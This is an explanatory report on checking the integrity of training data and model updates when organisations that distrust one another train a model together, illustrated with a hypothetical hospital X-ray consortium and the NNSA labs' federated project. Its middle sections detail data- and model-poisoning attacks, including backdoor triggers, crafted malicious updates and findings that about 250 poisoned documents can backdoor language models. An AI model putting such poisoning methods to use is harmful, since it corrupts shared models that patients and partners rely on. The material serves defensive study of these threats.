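# Verifying the integrity of training data and model updates in collaborative machine learning between organisations that do not trust one another

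## Training a model with partners who do not trust one another

In collaborative machine learning, several organisations train one model together, and each keeps data that the others may not inspect. A model trained on several hospitals' records learns from more kinds of patient than any one hospital treats, but health-privacy law restricts sharing those records. Similar limits apply to banks' transactions and government laboratories' classified documents. Each partner therefore relies on contributions it cannot inspect, from organisations whose interests may differ from its own. Verifying integrity means checking that nobody tampered with those contributions or with the way the group combined them.

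*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) distinguishes "cross-silo" training, in which the participants are organisations, from the better-known setting in which up to millions of phones train a model together. There are usually fewer than a hundred organisations, and they know each other by name and can sign contracts. They also tend to take part in every round of training, so a dishonest one gets many chances to steer the result.

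Suppose five hospitals, A to E, want a model that reads chest X-rays and flags conditions such as a collapsed lung. Hospital A holds 40,000 labelled images, B 25,000, C 20,000, D 10,000 and E 5,000. A contractor runs the aggregator, the server that combines their work. One of the five hospitals may be dishonest, and the others do not know which.

### Three ways to train together

The hospitals could copy all 100,000 images to one machine and train there. Many organisations do roughly this today. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe groups that pool health records in commercial clouds and protect them with access controls, logging, encryption and data-use agreements. Pooled data is the easiest to check, because someone with the right access can open the images, look for duplicates and question odd labels. But every hospital has to trust the cloud provider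 with its patients' records. Allen and colleagues see promise in a variant that trains inside attested hardware, which hides the data from the machine's operator and signs a statement of what code it ran. However, only checks programmed in advance can then examine the images.

Federated learning sends the model to the data instead of collecting the data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) to train models on phone users' photos and typed text, which they preferred not to collect. When hospitals use it, each keeps its own images and shares only model updates. Allen and colleagues point out that it requires heavy communication, is less accurate than central training, and gives no assurance that participants contribute genuine data or run the computation correctly.

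The hospitals could also train inside multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols that let computers work on inputs without seeing them. In a common version, each hospital splits every number into random-looking shares that add up to it and gives the shares to different computers. No computer learns anything from its own share. Adding two hidden numbers is fast because each computer just adds the shares it holds, but multiplying them requires the computers to exchange messages, and training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications. Allen and colleagues cite a leading MPC system that needs about five minutes to produce one word fragment from a language model with seven billion parameters, and training a model takes far more computation than running it like this. They add that MPC by itself produces no proof that an outsider could check later.

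### One round of federated learning

Most mechanisms for checking partners apply at some step in a federated round. When all five hospitals take part, a round of McMahan and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows.

1. The aggregator sends the current model, a list of parameters $w_t$, to every hospital.
2. Each hospital divides its images into small batches. For each batch $b$ it works out how the model's error $\ell$ changes with each parameter (the gradient) and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It goes through all its images an agreed number of times.
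3. Each hospital $k$ sends its changed parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator averages what it receives, and the next round starts from the result.

The average gives each hospital a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $K$ is the number of partners, $n_k$ the number of examples that partner $k$ holds and $n$ the total. The weights in the example are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 0.50 and the hospitals return 0.52, 0.54, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.60. The new value is 0.208 + 0.135 + 0.100 + 0.048 + 0.030 = 0.521. If each hospital takes only one step on all its data, it can instead send its gradient and let the aggregator take the step, with the same result.

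McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on pairs of neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters produced a bad model. But when both started from the same parameters and then trained on separate sets of 600 examples, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network. This is why each round begins by sending every participant the same model, and averaging may fail if some receive a different one.

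The formula includes no check on the $n_k$ that each hospital reports. If E claims 45,000 images when it has 5,000, its weight rises from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. The formula also sets no limit on the values that a hospital sends.

### Who sees what

| Arrangement | Who can see a hospital's images | Who can see its update | What the other hospitals receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling on one machine | The machine's operator, unless the hardware hides them | There are no separate updates | The finished model |
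| Federated learning | That hospital | The aggregator | The shared model, every round |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | That hospital | Nobody else; the aggregator sees only the sum | The shared model, every round |
| MPC | That hospital | Nobody | Only the output agreed in advance |

Keeping the images on each participant's own systems does not fully protect them. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that someone who knows the previous model and a participant's gradient can in some cases work out a training example from them. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the aggregator learn only the sum of the updates.

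One way to do this is to add random masks that cancel when the contributions are summed. Hospitals A and B agree on a secret random number, say 7, which A adds to its weighted contribution and B subtracts from its own. In the example above, A's contribution is 0.208 and B's is 0.135, so A sends 7.208 and B sends −6.865. Each figure is meaningless alone, but together they add up to 0.343. Every pair of hospitals does the same for every parameter, using fresh random numbers drawn from a range wide enough to hide the real values. Practical protocols also include a way to recover when a participant drops out halfway.

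Secure aggregation hides a tampered update in the sum along with the honest ones. The aggregator receives only the total, 0.521, and cannot tell what E contributed. Defences that compare updates and discard outliers need access to each update separately, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats privacy and robustness to attack as goals in tension. Even without secure aggregation, the aggregator receives only parameters, not the images used to train them, and this can conceal faults. The survey gives the example of a participant whose software inverts the pixels, turning black to white, which the server cannot detect directly. If the images were pooled on one machine, anyone who opened the files would notice within minutes.

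### Four claims about a contribution

When a hospital says that its contribution is sound, it could mean several things. Two basic cryptographic tools help to separate them.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If hospital B publishes the hash of its image archive in January, anyone with access to the archive in June can recompute the hash and check whether even one pixel has changed. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one for a new file without the secret key is infeasible. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe cameras that sign each picture as they take it. They also note that the original signature no longer matches once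 someone crops or resizes the picture. Preparing X-rays for training usually involves such edits.

A contribution is *unaltered* if it matches what the partner registered earlier. It is *authentic* if it comes from the source and process the partner names. An update is *correctly computed* if it follows from the registered inputs by the agreed procedure. A contribution is *harmless* if training on it does not give the model hidden or degraded behaviour. A contribution can have some of these properties and lack others.

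Suppose hospital C has too few images of collapsed lungs. It generates 3,000 with an image model, registers the hash of the whole archive and does not change the archive afterwards. Every later comparison with the hash succeeds because the archive is unaltered, but it is not authentic, since 3,000 of its images do not show real patients.

Hospital B's images are authentic, and signatures show that they came from its own scanners. The agreement calls for five passes over the data in each round, but B makes only one to save computing time, so its update is not correctly computed.

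Someone at hospital E relabels as "healthy" every X-ray that shows both a collapsed lung and a small metal marker in the corner. E registers the altered archive and runs the agreed training code exactly as specified, so the update is correctly computed from the registered inputs. The model may still learn to miss collapsed lungs whenever the marker appears, which is a backdoor.

Hospital D finds forty wrong labels after registration and corrects them without telling its partners. The change is harmless and slightly improves the model, but the archive no longer matches its registered hash, so a strict check would reject it.

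Allen and colleagues similarly distinguish the integrity of a computation from the integrity of its data, and warn that a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular website without proving that it is raining. In the same way, a radiologist's genuine signature on a label shows who made the diagnosis, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. Harmlessness is even harder to establish, because it depends on how the model will behave on X-rays that nobody has taken yet, whereas a record or an agreed procedure can in principle settle the other claims.

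### Who might cheat, and how

How much checking the hospitals need depends on whom they are worried about. The mildest case is an honest but careless partner that exports its images with inverted pixels or attaches labels to the wrong patients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes such failures as generally less damaging than attacks, but potentially more common. A signature does not catch these errors, because the careless hospital will sign its data without knowing it is faulty.

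A cost-cutting partner wants the finished model but would rather not pay for its share of the training. It might skip passes over its data, train on only a tenth of its images, or return the model it received with a little random noise added. It does not want to ruin a model it plans to use. Because it is only trying to save money, a moderate chance of being caught and penalised may be enough to deter it from cheating.

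That reasoning fails for a saboteur, who wants a particular outcome and may accept some risk to get it. The saboteur can change training examples (data poisoning) or send an update built to steer the model (model poisoning). Poisoned data affects the aggregator only by changing the update, so model poisoning is at least as powerful, and the survey conjectures that it is strictly more so. The cross-silo setting suits this attacker, who receives the full model each round and can adjust the next attack accordingly. Much of the literature goes further and assumes a "Byzantine" participant, one that may send anything, so that a defence need not guess the attacker's plan.

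Partners may also collude. Two hospitals that coordinate their updates can make an attack both stronger and harder to detect. Small groups are also vulnerable because many protocols rely on an honest majority. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), for instance, allows for malicious participants only if they are too few to win a majority vote, which would take just three of five hospitals. According to the same paper, participants may also be competitors who want to learn about each other's data. If four of the five hospitals collude and know the sum of all the updates, secure aggregation cannot protect the fifth, because they can subtract their own updates from the sum to find its update.

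Participants must also place some trust in the aggregator, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start. Many privacy protocols assume that it is "honest but curious", meaning that it combines the updates faithfully but tries to learn what it can from them. A malicious aggregator could drop hospital D's update, give A double weight or insert an update of its own. It could also send different parameters to different participants and learn about their data from how their replies differ. The protocol in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) aims to detect this attack. Hospitals that can communicate separately could catch the crude form of it by comparing hashes of the models they received. The hospitals and the aggregator therefore have to prove things to each other.

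### Three national laboratories, one model

The three laboratories of the United States' National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, each hold specialised data that they cannot easily share. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), commercial language models often do badly on the NNSA's questions, and the project's lead blames their lack of access to this data. Over about a year, the laboratories used federated learning to build a joint prototype called Chandler.

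In the system described in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a server at Sandia averages the model weights. Each laboratory runs client software on its own supercomputer, opens an encrypted tunnel to the server from its own side and sends only model weights through it. The team began with Meta's openly available Llama 3 models, at 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For trial data, it split a set of scientific preprints containing about two billion tokens (word fragments) three ways. Eight federated rounds with the 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours, including some queueing time. Training on all the text at one site took 45 hours, and training on Sandia's third alone took 15. The team then moved to the laboratories' own documents, which are unevenly distributed; Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens.

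The team also looked at a scheme in which a randomly chosen laboratory does the averaging instead of a fixed aggregator. It settled on a central server for the larger models because the client machines were short of memory, and one copy of the largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes. The other two laboratories therefore have to trust Sandia's server to average correctly.

Much of the arrangement depends on written agreement. Sandia Lab News credits a single memorandum of understanding between the laboratories' computing executives, covering data management and the transfer of weights, with making the exchange possible. The laboratories also coordinated how they processed their data so that the training software could read it. The technical measures mostly concern what leaves a site. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricted data never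 leaves the laboratory that owns it, and that reviews before release and other controls manage the remaining risk that the weights reveal something. Researchers tested the quality of the final model's output. With the public preprints, they could also compare the federated model with one trained on the pooled text, which is not possible with restricted documents.

None of the three accounts mentions a check that a laboratory's weights came from the documents it said it was using, or from the agreed amount of training. Of the four claims, the output tests address harmlessness, while authenticity and correct computation appear to rest on the memorandum and the laboratories' confidence in each other. That seems reasonable for three institutions under one agency. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), which proposes federated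 learning between states, also assumes "trusted partners". The five hospitals have no parent agency and may compete for patients, so a memorandum would do less for them. It would give them grounds to complain about a fault only if they had some other way to discover it.

The laboratories' workflow has since moved to classified machines and proprietary data. Kotevska and colleagues still list two relevant problems as open: measuring how much information the exchanged weights leak under realistic conditions, and agreeing on common standards for signatures, attestation and the rules each site uses to decide what to trust.

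## What a dishonest partner can do to the shared model

A hospital that wants to sabotage the X-ray model can make it worse at everything, or plant a backdoor and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. It can use data poisoning or model poisoning for either attack. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that a data poisoner still carries out the agreed training correctly, while a model poisoner need not.

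| | General degradation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Hospital E gives thousands of its X-rays wrong labels | E relabels only the X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and the metal marker |
| Model poisoning | E sends numbers that pull the average away from a good model | E sends an update built to make the model miss collapsed lungs when the marker is present |

General degradation is easier to notice than a backdoor. The hospitals can detect it by setting aside some X-rays that nobody trains on and checking whether the model's accuracy on them falls. A model with a backdoor can pass the same test because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) also consider a milder form of sabotage, in which the model still learns but takes much longer, so training costs more.

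### Making the model useless

With plain averaging, the smallest partner can move the result as far as the largest. In the round worked through earlier, the weighted contributions of hospitals A to D add up to 0.491, and E has a weight of 0.05. If E wants the new parameter to be 0.100 instead of 0.521, it sends −7.82, since 0.05 × −7.82 = −0.391. An aggregator that sees each update could reject this one because it is so far from values like 0.52 and 0.54, but under secure aggregation nobody would see it.

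Bouaziz and colleagues compared this kind of attack with data poisoning on neural networks, using a standard set of small colour pictures in ten categories. When the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the gradients and the learner simply averaged all the gradients, accuracy never rose above about 10 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

The researchers then limited the attacker to supplying images. Under stochastic gradient descent, the method the hospitals use in each round, poisoning 1 per cent of the images made training collapse in three runs out of four. Under Adam, a common variant that rescales each step, the same share lowered the best accuracy only from 67 per cent to about 66 and delayed it by one or two passes over the data. With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, accuracy still reached 61 to 63 per cent, but took between 17 and 34 passes instead of four.

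The attacker in these experiments saw the model's current parameters before every step and made new images to suit them. A hospital that has to finalise its archive before training starts cannot do this. The attack became weaker when the researchers required the poisoned images to stay close to real ones, as they would have to if a radiologist might look at them.

Differences between the honest hospitals make the problem harder. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a limit on any gradient-based training method when $f$ of $n$ partners train on poisoned data. In the worst case, the remaining error is at least proportional to

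$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta^2$ bounds how widely the honest partners' gradients spread around their average, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the error rises away from the best model. With one dishonest hospital in five, $f/n$ is 0.2. Doubling the spread of the honest gradients quadruples the limit. A hospital that treats mostly children and one that treats mostly elderly patients will send different updates even when both are honest, which makes it easier for a bad update to pass as normal. The proof covers a class of well-behaved training problems, and deep networks may not belong to it.

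The same paper shows that a suitable robust method gets about as close to the best model even if the dishonest partners send arbitrary updates, so by that measure the two kinds of attacker can do similar damage. However, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a difference between them when they studied performance on examples the model has not seen. They measured how much the model's error on an example can change when one honest training example is replaced, because a model that depends heavily on single examples may do worse on new ones. For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, data poisoning adds a term of order $\frac{f}{n-f}$ to this sensitivity. If at least a third of the partners send arbitrary updates, the added term is at least of order $\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$.

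With two dishonest hospitals out of five, these expressions come to 0.67 and 1.41. Unknown constants multiply both, so the numbers give only a rough idea of the gap. With one dishonest hospital, which is less than a third of the group, the proof does not establish a gap. The proof also shows that an attacker that can send anything gets its extra power from watching the other partners' messages and changing its behaviour in response, while a data poisoner has committed to one dataset.

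### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining up to that time. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text and used three random seeds for each set-up, training 72 models in total.

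The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

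Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

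This gives a consortium more reason to worry about a small partner. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Suppose a backdoor in the X-ray model needed 1 per cent of the 100,000 images. Hospital E would have to alter 1,000 of its 5,000 images, a fifth of its archive. If new members brought the total to a million images, E would need 10,000, twice as many as it has. But if the attack needs about 250 examples whatever the total, E would have to alter only 5 per cent of its archive, even after the consortium grows. Each new member could also supply the 250 examples.

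The figure of 250 comes from language models and may be quite different for X-rays. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more harmful behaviour. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic also argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their examples into the training set, rather than producing enough of them. A consortium partner does not face that obstacle, because it supplies training data.

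### When the poison is spread across partners

Souly and colleagues trained on one pooled body of text. In federated learning, averaging a poisoned update with honest ones may dilute a backdoor. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tests how far this protects the model. All ten participants follow the procedure honestly, but some of their data comes from public or crowd-sourced collections that an outsider has poisoned. A hospital that adds labelled X-rays from the internet to its archive would be in the same position.

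Over 100 rounds, the researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer questions from two public datasets. Participants held similar data. The trigger was an ordinary adverb in some runs and a meaningless string of letters in others. When poisoned examples made up 10 per cent of the data and every participant had some, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer about 93 to 99.5 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the success rate was still above 70 per cent. Accuracy on normal questions fell only slightly.

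At the same poison ratio of 10 per cent, the backdoor worked less than 1 per cent of the time when only one of the ten participants had poisoned data. With four affected participants, it worked more than 60 per cent of the time. The paper appears to count the ratio within each affected participant's own data. If so, poisoned examples made up about 1 per cent of the total data with one affected participant and about 4 per cent with four.

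Zhao and colleagues explain the increase by treating the backdoor as a signal. Updates from affected participants all push the model in a similar direction, so their effects add up in the average. They measured the strength of this push by comparing the updates of affected and clean participants, which the hospitals could not do because they do not know who is affected. The push grows quickly at first, then fades because the poisoned examples cause little error once the model has learned the backdoor. The affected participants' updates then look much like everyone else's, so an inspection that starts late in training might find nothing unusual.

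Two of the three defences in the paper kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, although the abstract describes existing defences as fundamentally ineffective against this threat.

The backdoor failed when one participant was affected, which is only partly reassuring for the hospitals. That participant was honest, and nine-tenths of its data was clean. A saboteur could poison far more of its archive or alter its update directly. Hospital A has 40 per cent of the weight, so averaging would also dilute its update less than that of one participant in ten. Neither experiment shows how well E would do with 250 poisoned X-rays under federated averaging.

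*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest aggregator, like a dishonest partner, can plant a backdoor in the shared model.

### Correct computation on poisoned data

Every participant in Zhao and colleagues' experiments computed its updates correctly, and the model still acquired a backdoor. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved a more general result in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022). Under certain conditions, a partner that can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients can also do so by computing gradients correctly on false data.

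The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each partner $n$ has its own model $\theta_n$ alongside the shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_{n} \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n)$$

The first sum measures how badly each partner's model fits that partner's data $\mathcal{D}_n$. The second is a penalty that grows as a partner's model moves away from the shared one. If the penalty is very strong, the models are nearly identical and the method becomes ordinary federated learning.

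The theorem needs these assumptions:

- Each $\mathcal{L}_n$ is convex, and the size of the training step stays constant.
- The penalty is one of three standard functions of the distance between the models.
- A partner that supplies enough data consistent with some model will, with high probability, end up with nearly that model as its own, whatever the others supply.
- The false gradients converge, meaning that they settle towards a fixed value.

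Take any target model $\theta^\dagger$ and a dishonest partner $s$. The theorem states that $s$ can bring the shared model to $\theta^\dagger$ with converging false gradients if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a dataset $\mathcal{D}_s$ that brings the result of correct training, $\rho^*$, within $\varepsilon$ of the target:

$$\lVert \rho^* - \theta^\dagger \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

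The proof connects the two attacks through a false local model. If the false gradients converge, some fixed local model would produce almost the same gradient and so almost the same shared model. By the third assumption, honest training on a large enough set of examples labelled by that local model will then reproduce it. Conversely, a partner that trains on the false dataset is already sending gradients that lead to the target.

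Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. One attacker with 2,000 data points made the shared model mislabel the digits, despite 60,000 honest examples from ten other users. Some pixel values in the attacker's images lay outside the valid range, and a version of the attack restricted to valid pixels needed far more data. An attack with false gradients succeeded when the penalty used the squared distance but failed when it used the unsquared distance.

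The theorem mostly does not cover deep networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so data consistent with a network does not identify one set of parameters. The theorem does essentially apply if the hospitals take a pretrained network, freeze everything except its last layer and train that layer as a linear classifier, though an attacker would also need to be able to create images with the right internal representation. For networks trained in full, Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. In those experiments, poisoned data was sometimes devastating but less reliable than false gradients.

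A partner that computes correctly can therefore still do harm, even if it opens its whole archive to an auditor. Hospital E could insist that its unusual labels are honest. According to the 2022 paper, discarding a participant's data because it is an outlier may discard a minority's view. The outlier here may be the only hospital that treats a certain group of patients.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also use the theorem to show that known limits on defences against false gradients apply to poisoned data. With $F$ dishonest partners out of $N$, no method can guarantee that the shared model stays closer to the average of the honest partners' preferred models than $\frac{F}{N-F}$ times the largest distance between any two of those models. Among five hospitals, this factor is a quarter if one is dishonest and two-thirds if two are. If three are dishonest, no such guarantee is possible.

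Checking the computation is still useful, because an attacker can then influence the model only through its data. If the hospitals also have to commit to their data in advance, the attacker can no longer create new poisoned data in response to each version of the model, as Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker did.

### Evidence from real incidents

None of these studies reports an attack on a real model that several organisations trained together. The researchers proved theorems or staged the attacks themselves. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because their backdoors did not go through realistic later training. The "real case" that Zhao and colleagues describe is a conversation in which a user tells ChatGPT to add a malicious link whenever a question contains certain common words. They warn that such conversations could end up in training data, but do not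 report that one did.

There is more evidence of manipulation on public platforms. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed to fake reviews and to Facebook's removal of around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 as signs of how often people fabricate activity to influence algorithms. But people can open fake accounts easily and anonymously, whereas the five hospitals know each other and have signed contracts, so this evidence is of little use for estimating how often a hospital would cheat.

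The lack of a case in this research is also only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and the partners cannot search each other's archives for poisoned examples. If the X-ray model started to miss collapsed lungs, the hospitals might blame a faulty scanner or careless labelling, and without good records they could not trace the fault to one partner's data.

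## Records of where training data came from

To trace a fault to one partner's data, the hospitals need records that begin well before training. A provenance record is a signed statement of where a piece of data came from and what people or software did to it. If every step leaves a record that points to the previous record, an auditor can trace an image in the training set back to the scanner that took it.

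### One X-ray from scanner to training set

One of hospital B's 25,000 images, an X-ray of a collapsed lung, might go through five steps before the model trains on it, and each step needs a record.

| Step | Who signs | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The scanner | Its serial number, the date and time, a code in place of the patient's name, the hash of the raw image |
| Release for research | The hospital's data office | The patient's consent, a licence or another legal basis, the permitted uses, the identifying details that the office removed, the hash of the cleaned image |
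| Labelling | The radiologist | The label "collapsed lung", the date, the hash of the image and label together |
| Preprocessing | The server that runs the software | The software version, the crop and resize settings, the hash of the resulting image and its label |
| Assembly | The data manager | The hashes of all images and labels in the archive, and which ones are for training and which for testing |

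Each record after the first also contains the hash of the previous record. Record $i$ and its signature are

$$r_i = \big(m_i,\; H(x_i),\; H(r_{i-1})\big), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}(r_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the description of the step, $x_i$ is the image after the step, including any label, $H$ is the hash function and $k_i$ is the signer's secret key. Suppose someone later changes the label to "healthy". The labelling record no longer matches, so they have to write a new one and sign it with the radiologist's key. The new record has a different hash, so they also have to replace the preprocessing record, which needs the server's key, and then the assembly record, which needs the data manager's. One employee is unlikely to hold all three keys.

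The assembly record points back to 25,000 chains. Stokes, England and Kane proposed this kind of structure for machine learning in 2021, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Every dataset, piece of training software and model has a signed "manifest" that points to the manifests of whatever went into it. They wanted an alternative to statistical detectors of poisoned data, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Comparing hashes is far more reliable, but it only detects changes made after signing.

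The auditor also needs the earlier versions of the image, because a hash can't be checked without the file. If B keeps the cleaned image, the auditor can run the recorded software on it with the recorded settings and check that the result matches the recorded hash.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain can fail at its first link. If the scanner cannot sign, the records start at whichever server first stores the image, and the image is unprotected until then. Even if the scanner can sign, a technician may enter the wrong patient code, and the scanner will produce a validly signed record that contains the error.

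Labels need as much protection as images. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the annotations, the split between training and test sets, or the order in which the model sees the data. If a radiologist signs the image and its label together, hospital E's data manager cannot change "collapsed lung" to "healthy" without the radiologist's key. If a hospital instead uses software to extract labels from old written reports, the signature comes from whoever runs the software, and no doctor has vouched for the label.

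Preprocessing a scan, for example by cropping it, invalidates the scanner's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but Balan and colleagues note that everyone then has to trust the software, and an attacker who compromises it can forge signatures on any image. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, removes the need for that trust. The hospital can prove that the cropped image came from a signed original while keeping the original private.

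Such proofs used to be slow. According to Balan and colleagues, an early system, PhotoProof, took 306 seconds to prove an edit to an image only 128 by 128 pixels in size. At that rate, one machine would need almost three months for B's archive. A later system was about 100 times faster, which would cut this to less than a day for images of that size. Another can prove within a second that someone blacked out part of a very large image. Balan and colleagues still consider the path from raw data to training data a gap. Few systems prove that a hospital selected its images by the agreed rule, or that it correctly unpacked compressed files and converted them into the arrays of numbers that training software reads.

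A thief who has the radiologist's key can sign false labels that pass every check. Dated signatures limit the damage only if the dates are reliable, and Stokes and colleagues warn that a signer can set its own clock wrong. They suggest a trusted timestamp service or a shared ledger that preserves the order of entries. With either one, someone who steals a key in June cannot add a record dated January, and the partners can reject whatever the key signed after the theft.

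None of this stops an insider who signs false data. If E's radiologist and data manager agree to mislabel X-rays, every hash will still match and every signature will be genuine. In a consortium the signer may be the attacker, so it is too strong to say, as Stokes and colleagues do, that the system's integrity "is assured" once the hashes of its data, software and model check out.

### Content Credentials for datasets

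The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed records attached to media files, called Content Credentials. Some cameras and image generators add them automatically. A credential contains a manifest, which lists statements about the file's origin and any "ingredients", the files used to make it.

If a hospital keeps its dataset in one file, one credential with one hash can cover it. Most dataset formats have no room for a manifest, so C2PA suggests putting it in a separate "sidecar" file that gives the dataset's location. This is simple, but if one pixel changes, the whole file fails the check and the hash doesn't show which image changed.

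For a dataset in many files, a top-level credential can list each file as an ingredient, and each image may have its own credential from the scanner. Or the manifest can include a list of file locations and hashes. With a common 32-byte hash, the list for B's 25,000 images would take up about 800 kilobytes, plus the file locations. If a check failed, the list would show which image had been altered. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single root, can replace the list with one short value. C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation sets, so that others can check whether the sets resemble each other or whether the developer picked easy test cases. In federated learning, only someone with access to the images can check this.

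The same format works for models. C2PA treats a fine-tuned model as a product of two ingredients, the original model and the new dataset. Each intermediate version saved during training should list the previous version and the training data. The hospitals could similarly list the previous shared model and the five updates in each round's record. The record would show which updates the aggregator claims to have combined, but not whether it averaged them correctly.

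Stokes and colleagues presented their 2021 proposal as a list of requirements for extending the C2PA standard, and its manifests closely resemble C2PA's. Both systems use certificates, in which an authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named organisation. The proposal covers training in more detail than C2PA does. Developers choose the batch size by experiment, so if the software is to check each batch as it reads it, the manifest needs a set of hashes for every size they might try. The proposal also sends every manifest, or its hash, to a ledger so that a signer cannot replace an old manifest unnoticed.

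The Data and Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, based its standards on what a buyer or user of data needs to know. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. "Data type" includes how the data was generated, so an honest hospital C would have to disclose its 3,000 artificial X-rays there. The fields also record facts that a hash cannot, such as whether patients agreed to commercial use. But the description still needs a hash and a signature to tie it to particular files, which the hospitals could provide by putting the eight fields inside a signed manifest.

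The alliance's standards have since moved to OASIS, a standards body. OASIS (2025) announced a committee to develop them further, whose backers include Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The *Call for Participation* describes tags for databases, tables and columns. These suit business records better than a folder of separate images. The committee's first draft is dated 7 May 2026, and the *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (OASIS, 2026) opened it to public review until 12 June.

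### What the official guidance asks for

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The American agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The guidance is not legally binding, but CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

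The guidance asks organisations to keep provenance records in a signed database that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. It also asks them to sign the original data, and anyone who revises the data to sign the revision, using signature methods that can withstand quantum computers. When someone crops, resizes or flips an image and keeps the result, the new version gets its own entry with a note of the change. Temporary changes are not recorded. Training software often flips or rotates images at random as it reads them and then discards the altered copies, so the database will not show the exact images used in training.

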